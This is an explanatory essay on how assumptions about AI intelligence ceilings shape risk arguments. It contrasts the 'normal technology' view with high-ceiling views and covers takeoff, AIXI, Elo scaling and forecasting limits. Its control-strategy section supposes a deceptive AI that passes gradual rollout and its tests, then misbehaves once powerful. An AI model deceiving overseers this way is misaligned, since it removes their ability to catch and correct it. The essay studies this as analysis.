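# How assumptions about intelligence ceilings shape AI risk arguments and strategy

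## What an intelligence ceiling is

An intelligence ceiling is a level of capability that an AI system cannot exceed because of physics, hardware, algorithms, data or the task itself. Most arguments about the dangers of AI assume something about where that level lies, often without stating it. For example, if AI could never be much better than the best human team, there would be much less reason to worry that machines will out-think every attempt to supervise them, but almost as much reason to worry that a careless operator might give an AI system control of a power grid.

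Headroom on a task is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. On a low-ceiling view, AI has little headroom above skilled humans who use AI tools, at least on the tasks that matter for power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", hold a view of this kind. On a high-ceiling view, the limits lie far above human ability, which leaves room for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large human organisations, across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Without a limit on their technology, the experts could build a superintelligence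 and ask it for the answer.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for a fast takeoff in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument tacitly repeats this step, with each machine designing its successor. Good gave no level at which the sequence stops. But the argument needs some headroom, and if there were only a little, the explosion would end almost as soon as it began.

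Early growth is a poor guide to the height of a ceiling. If capability A grows in proportion to itself, its growth rate is kA. A ceiling at K changes the rate to kA − kA²/K, so A follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at K. When A is a hundredth of K, the ceiling reduces growth by only one per cent. With ordinary measurement noise, anyone tracking progress at that stage could hardly tell whether the ceiling was a hundred times the current level or a million times.

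### Where improvement may stop

Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game whose rules favour the other side, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical ideal of such a reasoner. It earns the highest average reward across all computable environments when simpler environments are given more weight. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach it from below. AIXI is best only on average, so a specialised agent could still beat it in a particular environment.

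Below that is a limit on intelligence per unit of resource. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can support. Landauer's principle, for instance, sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Ord gives the example of the solar system, which has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. If intelligence at the largest scale needs the energy of many stars, it will have to wait for a slow expansion through space.

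Actual machines may stop well short of this because of how people build them. The hardware paradigm may have a ceiling, since even the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows. Genewein and colleagues mention data movement as one way this ceiling could limit AI. As models grow, chips can spend more time moving data to and from memory, or between one another, than computing. The algorithmic paradigm may also have a ceiling, since even the best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power. Today's models are weak at continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after training ends. If pretrained networks could never gain that ability, adding more chips would not overcome the limit.

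Training data can also fall short, in content as well as quantity. Ord mentions that the available data do not fully capture local context or knowledge that people cannot put into words. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as now, but with the text containing only science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation. This intuition concerns a system that learns from text, and it applies less to one that can make its own observations.

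Ord's last category covers stalls that come earlier than any of these because of limitations in the AI that starts the process. For example, an agent might repeatedly redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, while the model inside stays the same. After a few rounds of improvement, there would be little left to improve in the scaffold. A subtler stall could come from evaluation, because a system that improves itself needs some signal of what counts as better. Genewein and colleagues think no one has yet solved the problem of producing such a signal quickly for general abilities beyond the human level.

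An AI system stops improving when it reaches its lowest ceiling. If physics allowed a million times human ability at some task but the available data supported only twice human ability, the AI would stop at twice. AI could therefore stall next year even if the physical limit is astronomically high. Genewein and colleagues also note that we cannot tell from the known fundamental limits whether a superintelligence could achieve particular feats, such as curing ageing.

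The low ceilings are also the ones that people can raise. Simulations and machine-generated practice problems may relieve a shortage of data, and a new kind of algorithm may replace the neural network. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether each obstacle would halt progress for years or merely slow it. But they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems, because computers can run faster, copy themselves exactly and share what they learn. Many copies working together may therefore exceed the ceiling on a single system.

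### Two ways for headroom to be small

Tic-tac-toe has no headroom because it is easy. An attentive adult never loses, so even a superintelligence could only draw against one. Long-range prediction of a chaotic system has little headroom because it is so hard that nobody can do it well.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely then extends the useful forecast by about twenty days, because the error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Each further twenty days requires another thousandfold improvement, so a millionfold improvement adds about forty days in total. Thermal noise and quantum effects eventually set a minimum error that no instrument can remove. The error that remains however good the predictor is called irreducible error. Weather forecasts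 already show this pattern. They are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten they do no better than historical averages for the place and season.

Poor human performance at a task does not by itself show whether a better mind would also do badly. A limit on prediction also does not translate directly into a limit on success. A good pinball player cannot forecast the ball's path after several bounces, but keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Similarly, a capable AI that could not predict a market or an election might still prepare for every likely outcome, or steer events towards outcomes it could handle.

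### Capability, power and speed

An intelligence ceiling may mean a maximum level of AI capability, a point beyond which more capability brings no more power, or a limit on how fast capability can rise. Any one of these limits could exist without the others.

Hendrik Luuk (2026) addresses the gap between capability and power in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He writes an agent's real-world competence as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, the set of actions the agent can actually carry out, each on a scale from zero to one. The formula is schematic, and nobody has measured its terms. Because every term includes C, an agent with no control has zero competence, however intelligent it is. If control is complete, the last term is large even when intelligence and knowledge are zero. A low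 ceiling on capability therefore does not guarantee a low ceiling on power, as the power grid example suggests, and even a very high ceiling on capability does not guarantee much power to an AI that cannot act on anything.

Luuk also models speed. An agent searches for productive ideas in a pool where only a fraction r are productive, and it has to test each idea it picks. With probability β, which represents intelligence, it picks the best idea available; otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive idea is therefore β + (1 − β)r. If a tenth of the ideas are productive, a perfect picker (β = 1) succeeds about 5.3 times as often as an ordinary one (β = 0.1). If only one in a hundred is productive, the advantage rises to about 9.2, and it can never exceed 10, the ratio of the two values of β. Both agents wait equally long for each test. In Luuk's simulations, where a physical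 test took a hundred times as long as a digital one, even the perfect picker needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

This result is limited because intelligence in the model only helps an agent choose among ideas already in the pool. It doesn't help the agent invent a faster test, learn more from each result or run a thousand tests at once, as clever experimenters do. The cap of ten also depends on setting the ordinary agent at 0.1. If Luuk's comparison had used 0.001, the cap would have been a thousand, and no measurement places human scientists on this scale. A more robust result is that a fixed waiting time per experiment slows every agent, whatever its intelligence.

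Ord derives a related limit from generation time, the time AI takes to go once around the loop of improving itself. This may be decades for a successor to today's chip-printing technology, months for a better way to train models, and seconds for a better scaffold. If generation time cannot fall below some minimum, and each loop multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles into a steady exponential. In Ord's sketch of the phases of an explosion, this minimum takes effect before any ceiling on capability does. Growth limited in this way can still be dangerously fast. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond, even under a modest ceiling on capability.

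### How far above us depends on the scale

Chess, where machines passed people long ago, shows how much the description of progress depends on the unit. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, after the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating of 1500 is about average, and one above 2000 marks an expert. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning: if a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

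E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 76 per cent. A lead of 400 gives odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The Elo scale is therefore logarithmic, and Ord uses it to show that the same progress can be described as linear or exponential. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, while their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially.

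*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traces chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds an average gain of 37.6 Elo points a year. Converted into odds, that is growth of 24 per cent a year, or nearly ninefold per decade. Over the same period, ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, which is a fourfold improvement in the odds. Returns to computing power therefore diminish steeply when measured in Elo points and mildly when measured in odds.

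Chess has a ceiling, which is perfect play. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, Elo ratings can't rise forever, because at some point opponents stop losing. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, guesses that the limit is about 4000. A reader who commented on the article had extrapolated from the frequency of draws and got 3800 or a little less. According to Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, the best human rating is still the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the January 2026 version of the program Stockfish at 3665 in its slowest games, up 225 points in six years, and the gain in its fastest games was 395 points. People and programs play in separate pools, so the gap of nearly 800 points between Carlsen and Stockfish is only a rough figure.

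The smaller gains in slow games could mean that Stockfish has little left to learn about chess, or that Elo ratings no longer reflect its improvement. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) shows that in correspondence chess, where players may take weeks over a move and consult programs, draws become more likely as the players get stronger, and Elo ratings then measure the differences between them poorly.

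Ord's other example applies to most practical work. Engineers may describe a system by how often it succeeds or by how long it runs between failures. As the success rate approaches 100 per cent, the time between failures goes to infinity, but this infinity comes from the choice of scale. If a human expert gets 99 per cent of cases right, the room for improvement is one percentage point on the first scale and unlimited on the second. Both descriptions are correct, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a better AI would matter, so the choice between them depends on the consequences. For a service that handles a million cases a day, going from 99 to 99.99 per cent cuts daily failures from 10,000 to 100.

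## The case that AI has little room above skilled humans

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the low-ceiling view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They avoid having to choose a scale for intelligence by asking about power instead, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects will take decades to spread through the economy. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

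### Power, tools and the fair comparison

People who expect superintelligence often place animals, humans and future machines along a single line of increasing intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure intelligence across species this way, and that the line leaves out how people became powerful. Humans today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. In that sense, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology.

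If tools count as part of human ability, so does AI. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI and people who use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent. For example, a better diagnostic model also improves the diagnoses of doctors who consult it, so the gap between the model and the doctors need not grow.

The claim that people with AI can match AI alone is partly true by definition, because a team can always copy the AI's answer. In chess, copying is about all the human partner can usefully do, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. If most work came to resemble chess, people with AI would still perform as well as AI alone, but they would be approving decisions they could not check. The comparison also assumes that the AI helping the humans reliably serves their goals. If an overseer's AI assistant has the same flaws as the system under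 review, the overseer has less help than it seems.

The argument therefore depends on chess being unusual. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is, because chess rewards long sequences of fast calculations and most real work does not. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far exceed human performance on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks.

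### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many other areas, irreducible error is high and human performance is already close to the limit this sets. They therefore predict that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events", such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They hold the forecasting prediction particularly for teams of people, and especially for teams with "simple automated tools". *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, says evidence will falsify both predictions.

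Some arithmetic shows why a better mind might gain little at forecasting. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, on the information available, an event has probability q, and the forecaster says p. The expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

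Skill can reduce only the second term. If q is 70 per cent and a decent forecaster says 60 per cent, the expected error is 0.22, of which 0.21 is irreducible. A perfect reasoner with the same information would reduce the expected error by less than 5 per cent.

However, new information can lower the first term. Suppose better polling could sort these 70 per cent events into two groups, with two-thirds having a 95 per cent chance of happening and one-third a 20 per cent chance. The irreducible error would then fall from 0.21 to 0.085, a far larger improvement than the perfect reasoner made. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new information can lower the limit in this way. They expect better data, better training and even AI research on forecasting to improve human forecasts. But they claim that forecasting does not benefit from huge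 amounts of computation as chess does, so expert teams with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the useful information in the data. Their claim would be wrong if an AI found a strong signal that those teams and tools kept missing, which would lower the error as better polling does.

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-takeoff scenario AI 2027, objected that there is no particular reason to expect evolution on the African savannah to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they think trained teams with modern data and methods perform near the limit, not people relying on biology alone. This is a fair answer to Alexander's point, but it leaves open how near the limit such teams are.

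The condition about self-interest considerably narrows the prediction about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an evaluation of language models in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others faced a small cost, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so an AI that succeeds here might still fail to talk an engineer into doing something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. If an AI persuaded more people only because it never got tired of arguing, the two sides could disagree about whether the prediction had failed.

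### Rising capability without rising power

Narayanan and Kapoor propose ceilings on AI's advantage over people who use AI and on the power people give it, but not on capability itself, which they accept is likely to increase indefinitely. In the guide they add that they expect slow effects on society even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

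Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about superintelligence as a causal chain in which more capability gives AI more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which here means getting a powerful AI to act as its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is easier to keep the AI from gaining power. Narayanan said on the podcast Hard Fork that power depends on the environment as well as the AI, and "that environment is something that we control" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). Luuk makes the same point with a formula in which an agent with no control has no competence.

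Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect AI to gain power slowly. Organisations usually want to see a system work on small decisions before they trust it with large ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would fail long before anyone let it run a factory. Learning in the real world also takes time. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because developers could not safely put large numbers of unproven cars on the road. And much of what organisations know is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

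Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggest that institutions' slowness to adopt AI does not reliably filter out faulty tools. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why institutions are slow to adopt complex models in medicine, but hospitals adopted this one before anyone noticed the fault.

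A deceptive AI would be a harder case, since it could behave well throughout a gradual rollout and misbehave only once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem, and point out that defenders can also use AI and can examine the inside of the model. Their view is reasonable if the AI is not much more capable than its overseers. But a much more capable AI may be able to identify the tests it faces and work out how to pass them, so their confidence depends partly on their earlier claim about AI-assisted humans. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, although rivalry between armed forces may create some of the strongest pressure to hand over control.

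They consider recursive self-improvement the development most likely to prove them wrong. Their main argument in the guide is that an AI cannot overcome external obstacles by improving its own design, since even a faster learner has to wait for a clinical trial. But they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of one.

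The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to this kind of scepticism, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he argues that the sceptics' reasons show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, and transform society more gradually, than believers in superintelligence expect. The best of these reasons do not count against the overall direction of change. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's own position, since they say they do not know what comes after the world they describe.

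### Kelly's finite minds and Deutsch's universal ones

In *The AI Cargo Cult: The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that there is much room above humans. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but this does not put squirrels above people on any general scale. Kelly thinks designers must trade some kinds of thinking off against others, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. He also argues that intelligence must be finite because every known physical quantity is finite, and asks what evidence we have "that the limit is not us".

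Even if intelligence is finite, its limit could be very far away. Speed is finite too, but light travels about 200 million times faster than a person walks. Kelly's point about experiments is stronger. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism", and says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Like the waiting times in Luuk's simulations, the need for experiments limits how fast an AI could make discoveries, but not necessarily how much it could eventually discover.

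The best reply to Kelly is the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. It grants that no mind can be infinite or good at everything, but argues that to be dangerous, an AI only has to beat people at the skills that matter for predicting and influencing the world. It could still be bad at other things. The post also argues that many human trade-offs come from biology. A bigger brain would need more energy, produce more heat and have trouble fitting through the birth canal, and that last constraint doesn't apply to a data centre. Human abilities also don't usually come at one another's expense, since people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. The reply removes Kelly's main reason for putting the limit near us, but showing that the limit is far away would take more evidence.

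Kelly denies that human minds are general, but the physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that they are completely general. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. The idea resembles universality in computing, where any universal computer can run every program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. On this view, a superintelligence might think faster and remember more than we do, but it could not have ideas that we could never understand, and we could use machines to extend our own speed and memory.

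Kelly reasonably objects to such arguments that computers are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory. Suppose an AI needs a day to find a way into a bank's computers, and the bank's staff need a year to understand what it did. The staff are universal explainers, but they would understand the attack only after the money was gone. Even if Deutsch is right, his argument rules out only an AI that understands things people never could, and much of the danger may come from speed.

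### The strategy that follows

If AI has little advantage over people who use it, controlling it becomes a more ordinary problem. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods between having a person approve every action and leaving safety decisions to the model. They suggest auditing systems before and during use, and monitoring them so that a person can step in when something unusual happens. They also include standard computer-security safeguards, such as giving a system only the access it needs. They oppose requiring approval for every action because the person would end up approving actions without properly checking them, or a less careful competitor would win.

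They would also put most defences near the place where harm occurs. A model writing a persuasive email has no information on whether it is for marketing or fraud, but email filters and browser warnings can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. For the same reason, they want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI in each sector, with some exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. Regulators could revoke a self-driving car company's licence, for example, and Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo partly because it lost a licence. In a conversation that O'Reilly published, Narayanan said that safety did not require extraordinary steps such as pausing AI or banning open-source AI.

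Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments might do this through export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On a high-ceiling view this makes sense, because a government can watch a few developers more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. They add that depending on a few models would create single points of failure, just as the widespread use of Microsoft Windows helped worms spread in the 2000s.

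Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and keep working. Many of the measures they propose would help however AI develops, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The value of others depends on where the ceiling lies. Open models and competition between developers spread power more widely if AI is normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. They reject numerical estimates of AI risk as a way to resolve this tradeoff, and advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously while preparing to change course. Changing course may come too late for open models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

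By November 2026 they had shifted their emphasis further towards changing institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They also want to remove some of the obstacles that slow AI's benefits, for example by finding faster ways to test drugs. This will take care, because similar obstacles elsewhere help limit AI's power.

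Narayanan now also sees a case for restricting one kind of AI development. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicted that even if AI could do every well-specified task in most cognitive jobs, people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. Relying on people for this work slows things down, but it also gives them regular chances to notice problems and intervene. An AI that built its successors in a closed loop, with no people involved, could remove those chances. Narayanan therefore considers the closed loop a better target for regulation than computing power.

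## The case that human ability is far below the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor put the limit on forecasting and persuasion close to what trained people with good tools already achieve. People who hold the high-ceiling view reply that human intelligence came from evolution, and nothing required evolution to reach the limit of any ability. They argue that it would therefore be an odd coincidence if the limit were at our level.

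### Where human intelligence came from

Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it could build brains only from living cells. The birth canal limits the brain's size, and so does energy, because the brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. *The Limits of Intelligence*, an article in Scientific American, raised the possibility that evolution has already brought neurons close to a physical limit on processing information. If so, no brain could be much more intelligent than ours, but that limit need not apply to a machine made of other parts.

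In *Science AMA series* (2014), a question-and-answer session on Reddit, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the book *Superintelligence* (2014), said humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilisation". He reasons that if intelligence rises slowly, and civilisation follows soon after a species becomes clever enough to start one, the first species to do so will be only just clever enough.

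This argument puts us near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, but it doesn't show how far we are from the maximum. It also assumes that limited brain power delayed civilisation. Bostrom (2009) called brain power arguably the main limit on the rate of human development in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book. Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to accumulated knowledge and tools. People with brains much like ours lived for a very long time before anyone farmed, which fits their account. But it also fits Bostrom's, because cleverer people might have accumulated knowledge faster.

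In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound on intelligence. He also considers the possibility that humans are at a local maximum, where every small change makes a mind worse even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely to stop AI, because minds can vary in so many ways that some path to greater intelligence probably remains open. Engineers can also go straight to a promising but very different design, whereas evolution needs every intermediate animal to survive.

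Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a related case. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), on a page called *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, they set aside whether machines could have some special human quality and focus on whether machines can predict and steer the world. MIRI's *The Problem* gives mental arithmetic as an example of a scientifically useful skill at which people are far from the best possible. It also describes how Go programs went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. If human ability were a natural limit, one would expect programs to slow down as they approached it.

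Go may be a misleading example because a program can practice without limit and gets a clear result after every game. But AI has also gone beyond people in mathematics, which is less like a game. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 AI proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force, can break down in a finite time. Proofs also have a clear test of success, though, so this case doesn't tell us much about politics or business.

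The argument from evolution is stronger for some skills than for others. Our ancestors had no need to prove theorems or design computer chips, so there was little selection pressure to be good at either. They did need to persuade one another and notice when someone was trying to manipulate them. The high-ceiling view is therefore harder to defend for persuasion, one of the two skills Narayanan and Kapoor chose, than for mathematics.

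### Broken records and rare talent

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote AI 2027, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. It accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It also doubts that there is a single human level, since the best person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world.

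Suppose a skill follows a bell curve. The best of 100 people would then be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. The AI Futures Project thinks talent has a longer tail than this, which would make the top performers even more exceptional. Either way, the best human performance so far depends on how many people have tried, so it is a poor estimate of what is possible.

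Forecasting is the group's main historical example. In 1980, someone naming the upper limit of forecasting ability would probably have chosen professional pundits. By 2010 they would have chosen individual "superforecasters", the unusually accurate people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and by 2020 they would have chosen teams of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor now name teams with simple automated tools. This history is a good reason to distrust any confident statement of the limit. However, each improvement came from people using better methods, so the history doesn't show that an AI would beat people who use the same methods.

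A reader who agreed with the group's overall view pointed out another weakness. Athletes keep breaking records, but often by smaller and smaller margins. If one generation takes four seconds off the record for the mile, the next takes off two, and the gains keep halving, runners will break the record forever but never lower it by more than eight seconds in total. A long run of broken records therefore doesn't rule out a limit just beyond the current record.

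The AI Futures Project concedes that there may be little room to forecast better than humans do. In a footnote, it says the limits "could be anywhere (including exactly where we are now)" and that Narayanan and Kapoor have given little evidence either way. It expects most cognitive skills to have a maximum above current human performance because there are so many of them. This is a reasonable guess about skills in general, but an AI's power would depend on which skills can be improved beyond the human level.

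The group makes a similar argument about learning in response to Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite the two decades spent on self-driving cars as evidence that AI learns slowly in the real world. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the task itself doesn't require decades of data. The same reader also objected that people may start with evolved abilities such as balance. Twenty hours would then understate the learning that driving requires, although an AI could also start with abilities from earlier training.

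### Whether "more intelligent" means anything

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nobody can rank different kinds of mind on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which uses the same style of argument to conclude that no machine could be larger than a human. A snake may be 40 feet long and six inches wide, and a person standing on a train is in one sense larger than the train. Size therefore has no single definition, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Similarly, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

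The parody is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, because a comparison can be clear at the extremes even if it is vague in the middle. It doesn't show that AI will reach those extremes. We can see that a jumbo jet is larger than a person, but people dispute whether anyone can build the AI equivalent of the jet.

### An ideal agent as the upper bound

Genewein and colleagues approach the question from above, with a theory called Universal AI. It rests on the Legg-Hutter score, which measures an agent's intelligence as its average performance across all tasks that a computer could simulate:

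score = Σ 2^(−K) × V.

The sum runs over every computable environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simpler environments count for more, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

AIXI has the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives each the weight 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across all the hypotheses, taking into account its own later observations and choices. This leads it to explore without a separate instruction to do so. It tries unfamiliar actions when the information is likely to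 increase later reward, and stops when it has learned enough.

No computer can run AIXI because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish, and no general method can identify all the ones that never finish in advance. A real system could test only programs up to a certain length, but each extra bit doubles the number of programs, so ten more bits would take about a thousand times as much computing. Genewein and colleagues therefore consider brute-force versions mainly of theoretical interest, though researchers have found more efficient approximations.

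The bound shows that intelligence, on this definition, has a maximum, and the theory gives no reason for intelligence to stop at the human level. The bound also limits how much any learner can get from its data, because no method of prediction makes fewer mistakes on average than the one AIXI uses. Genewein and colleagues think this gives some support to today's methods, because training a large network to predict text can be seen as a rough approximation of ideal prediction, but they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive.

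But the bound doesn't show how close a buildable system could come to it. Nobody can calculate the score of a human or a language model, so we can't say how far below it we are. The average also covers a vast number of environments unlike ours, so a high average need not mean great power in ours. In the standard theory, AIXI isn't part of the world it models. It models only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so it cannot represent itself as a machine that someone might switch off. Later versions of the theory try to fix this. Genewein and colleagues compare the situation to thermodynamics, which isn't enough by itself for an engineer to build a modern engine.

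The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective that we can define universal intelligence but not build it. Hoel draws on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that if all possible problems count equally, any method that does better on some must do worse on others. AIXI avoids this result because its score gives simple environments more weight. Hoel acknowledges such limits to the theorems and relies on a broader claim about trade-offs that resembles Kelly's. One reader replied that humans are still better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs are unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and humans may be far below that limit.

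### What digital minds gain from more computing power

The high-ceiling view also has a more practical basis. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes three ways a mind could exceed ours: by doing the same thinking faster, by combining many minds, or by doing kinds of thinking that people cannot. More computing power helps most directly with the first two. If a system as able as a good engineer ran a thousand times faster than a person, it would do a year's thinking in about nine hours.

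Genewein and colleagues list several advantages AI has over people that grow as computers improve. An AI can already read several books in seconds. It can also have a far larger working memory than a person and move to better hardware. Once one copy has learned a skill, developers can save its state and start thousands more copies with the same skill. Copies of a model can pool the adjustments that training makes to each, while people have to put what they know into words. People benefit from faster computers too, but not in all these ways, so the gap should widen. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, is growing about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3.

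Some popular comparisons exaggerate computers' advantage over brains. MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, but an AI wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because a single step of thought may take very many switches. Brains may also have advantages. Genewein and colleagues mention that analogue computation could in principle use less energy, and that our slow communication may force us to form the compact, abstract ideas that make us good at planning.

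### How far above us, and how much power

The limit could be above the human level but still close to it. If the best possible election forecasts were 5 per cent more accurate than those of the best human teams, for example, the argument from evolution and Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion would both be correct.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. If an AI 10 per cent more intelligent than people could design only a successor 5 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the gains kept halving, AI would level off about 21 per cent above us, however high the physical limit. He thinks the gains are more likely to grow, because modest differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. He points out that Turing helped give us the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.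 But one example is weak evidence about the rate of return, which nobody has measured.

Small gains can still matter in long tasks. If a plan has 100 steps that must all go right, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of success, the plan works 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it works 90 per cent of the time.

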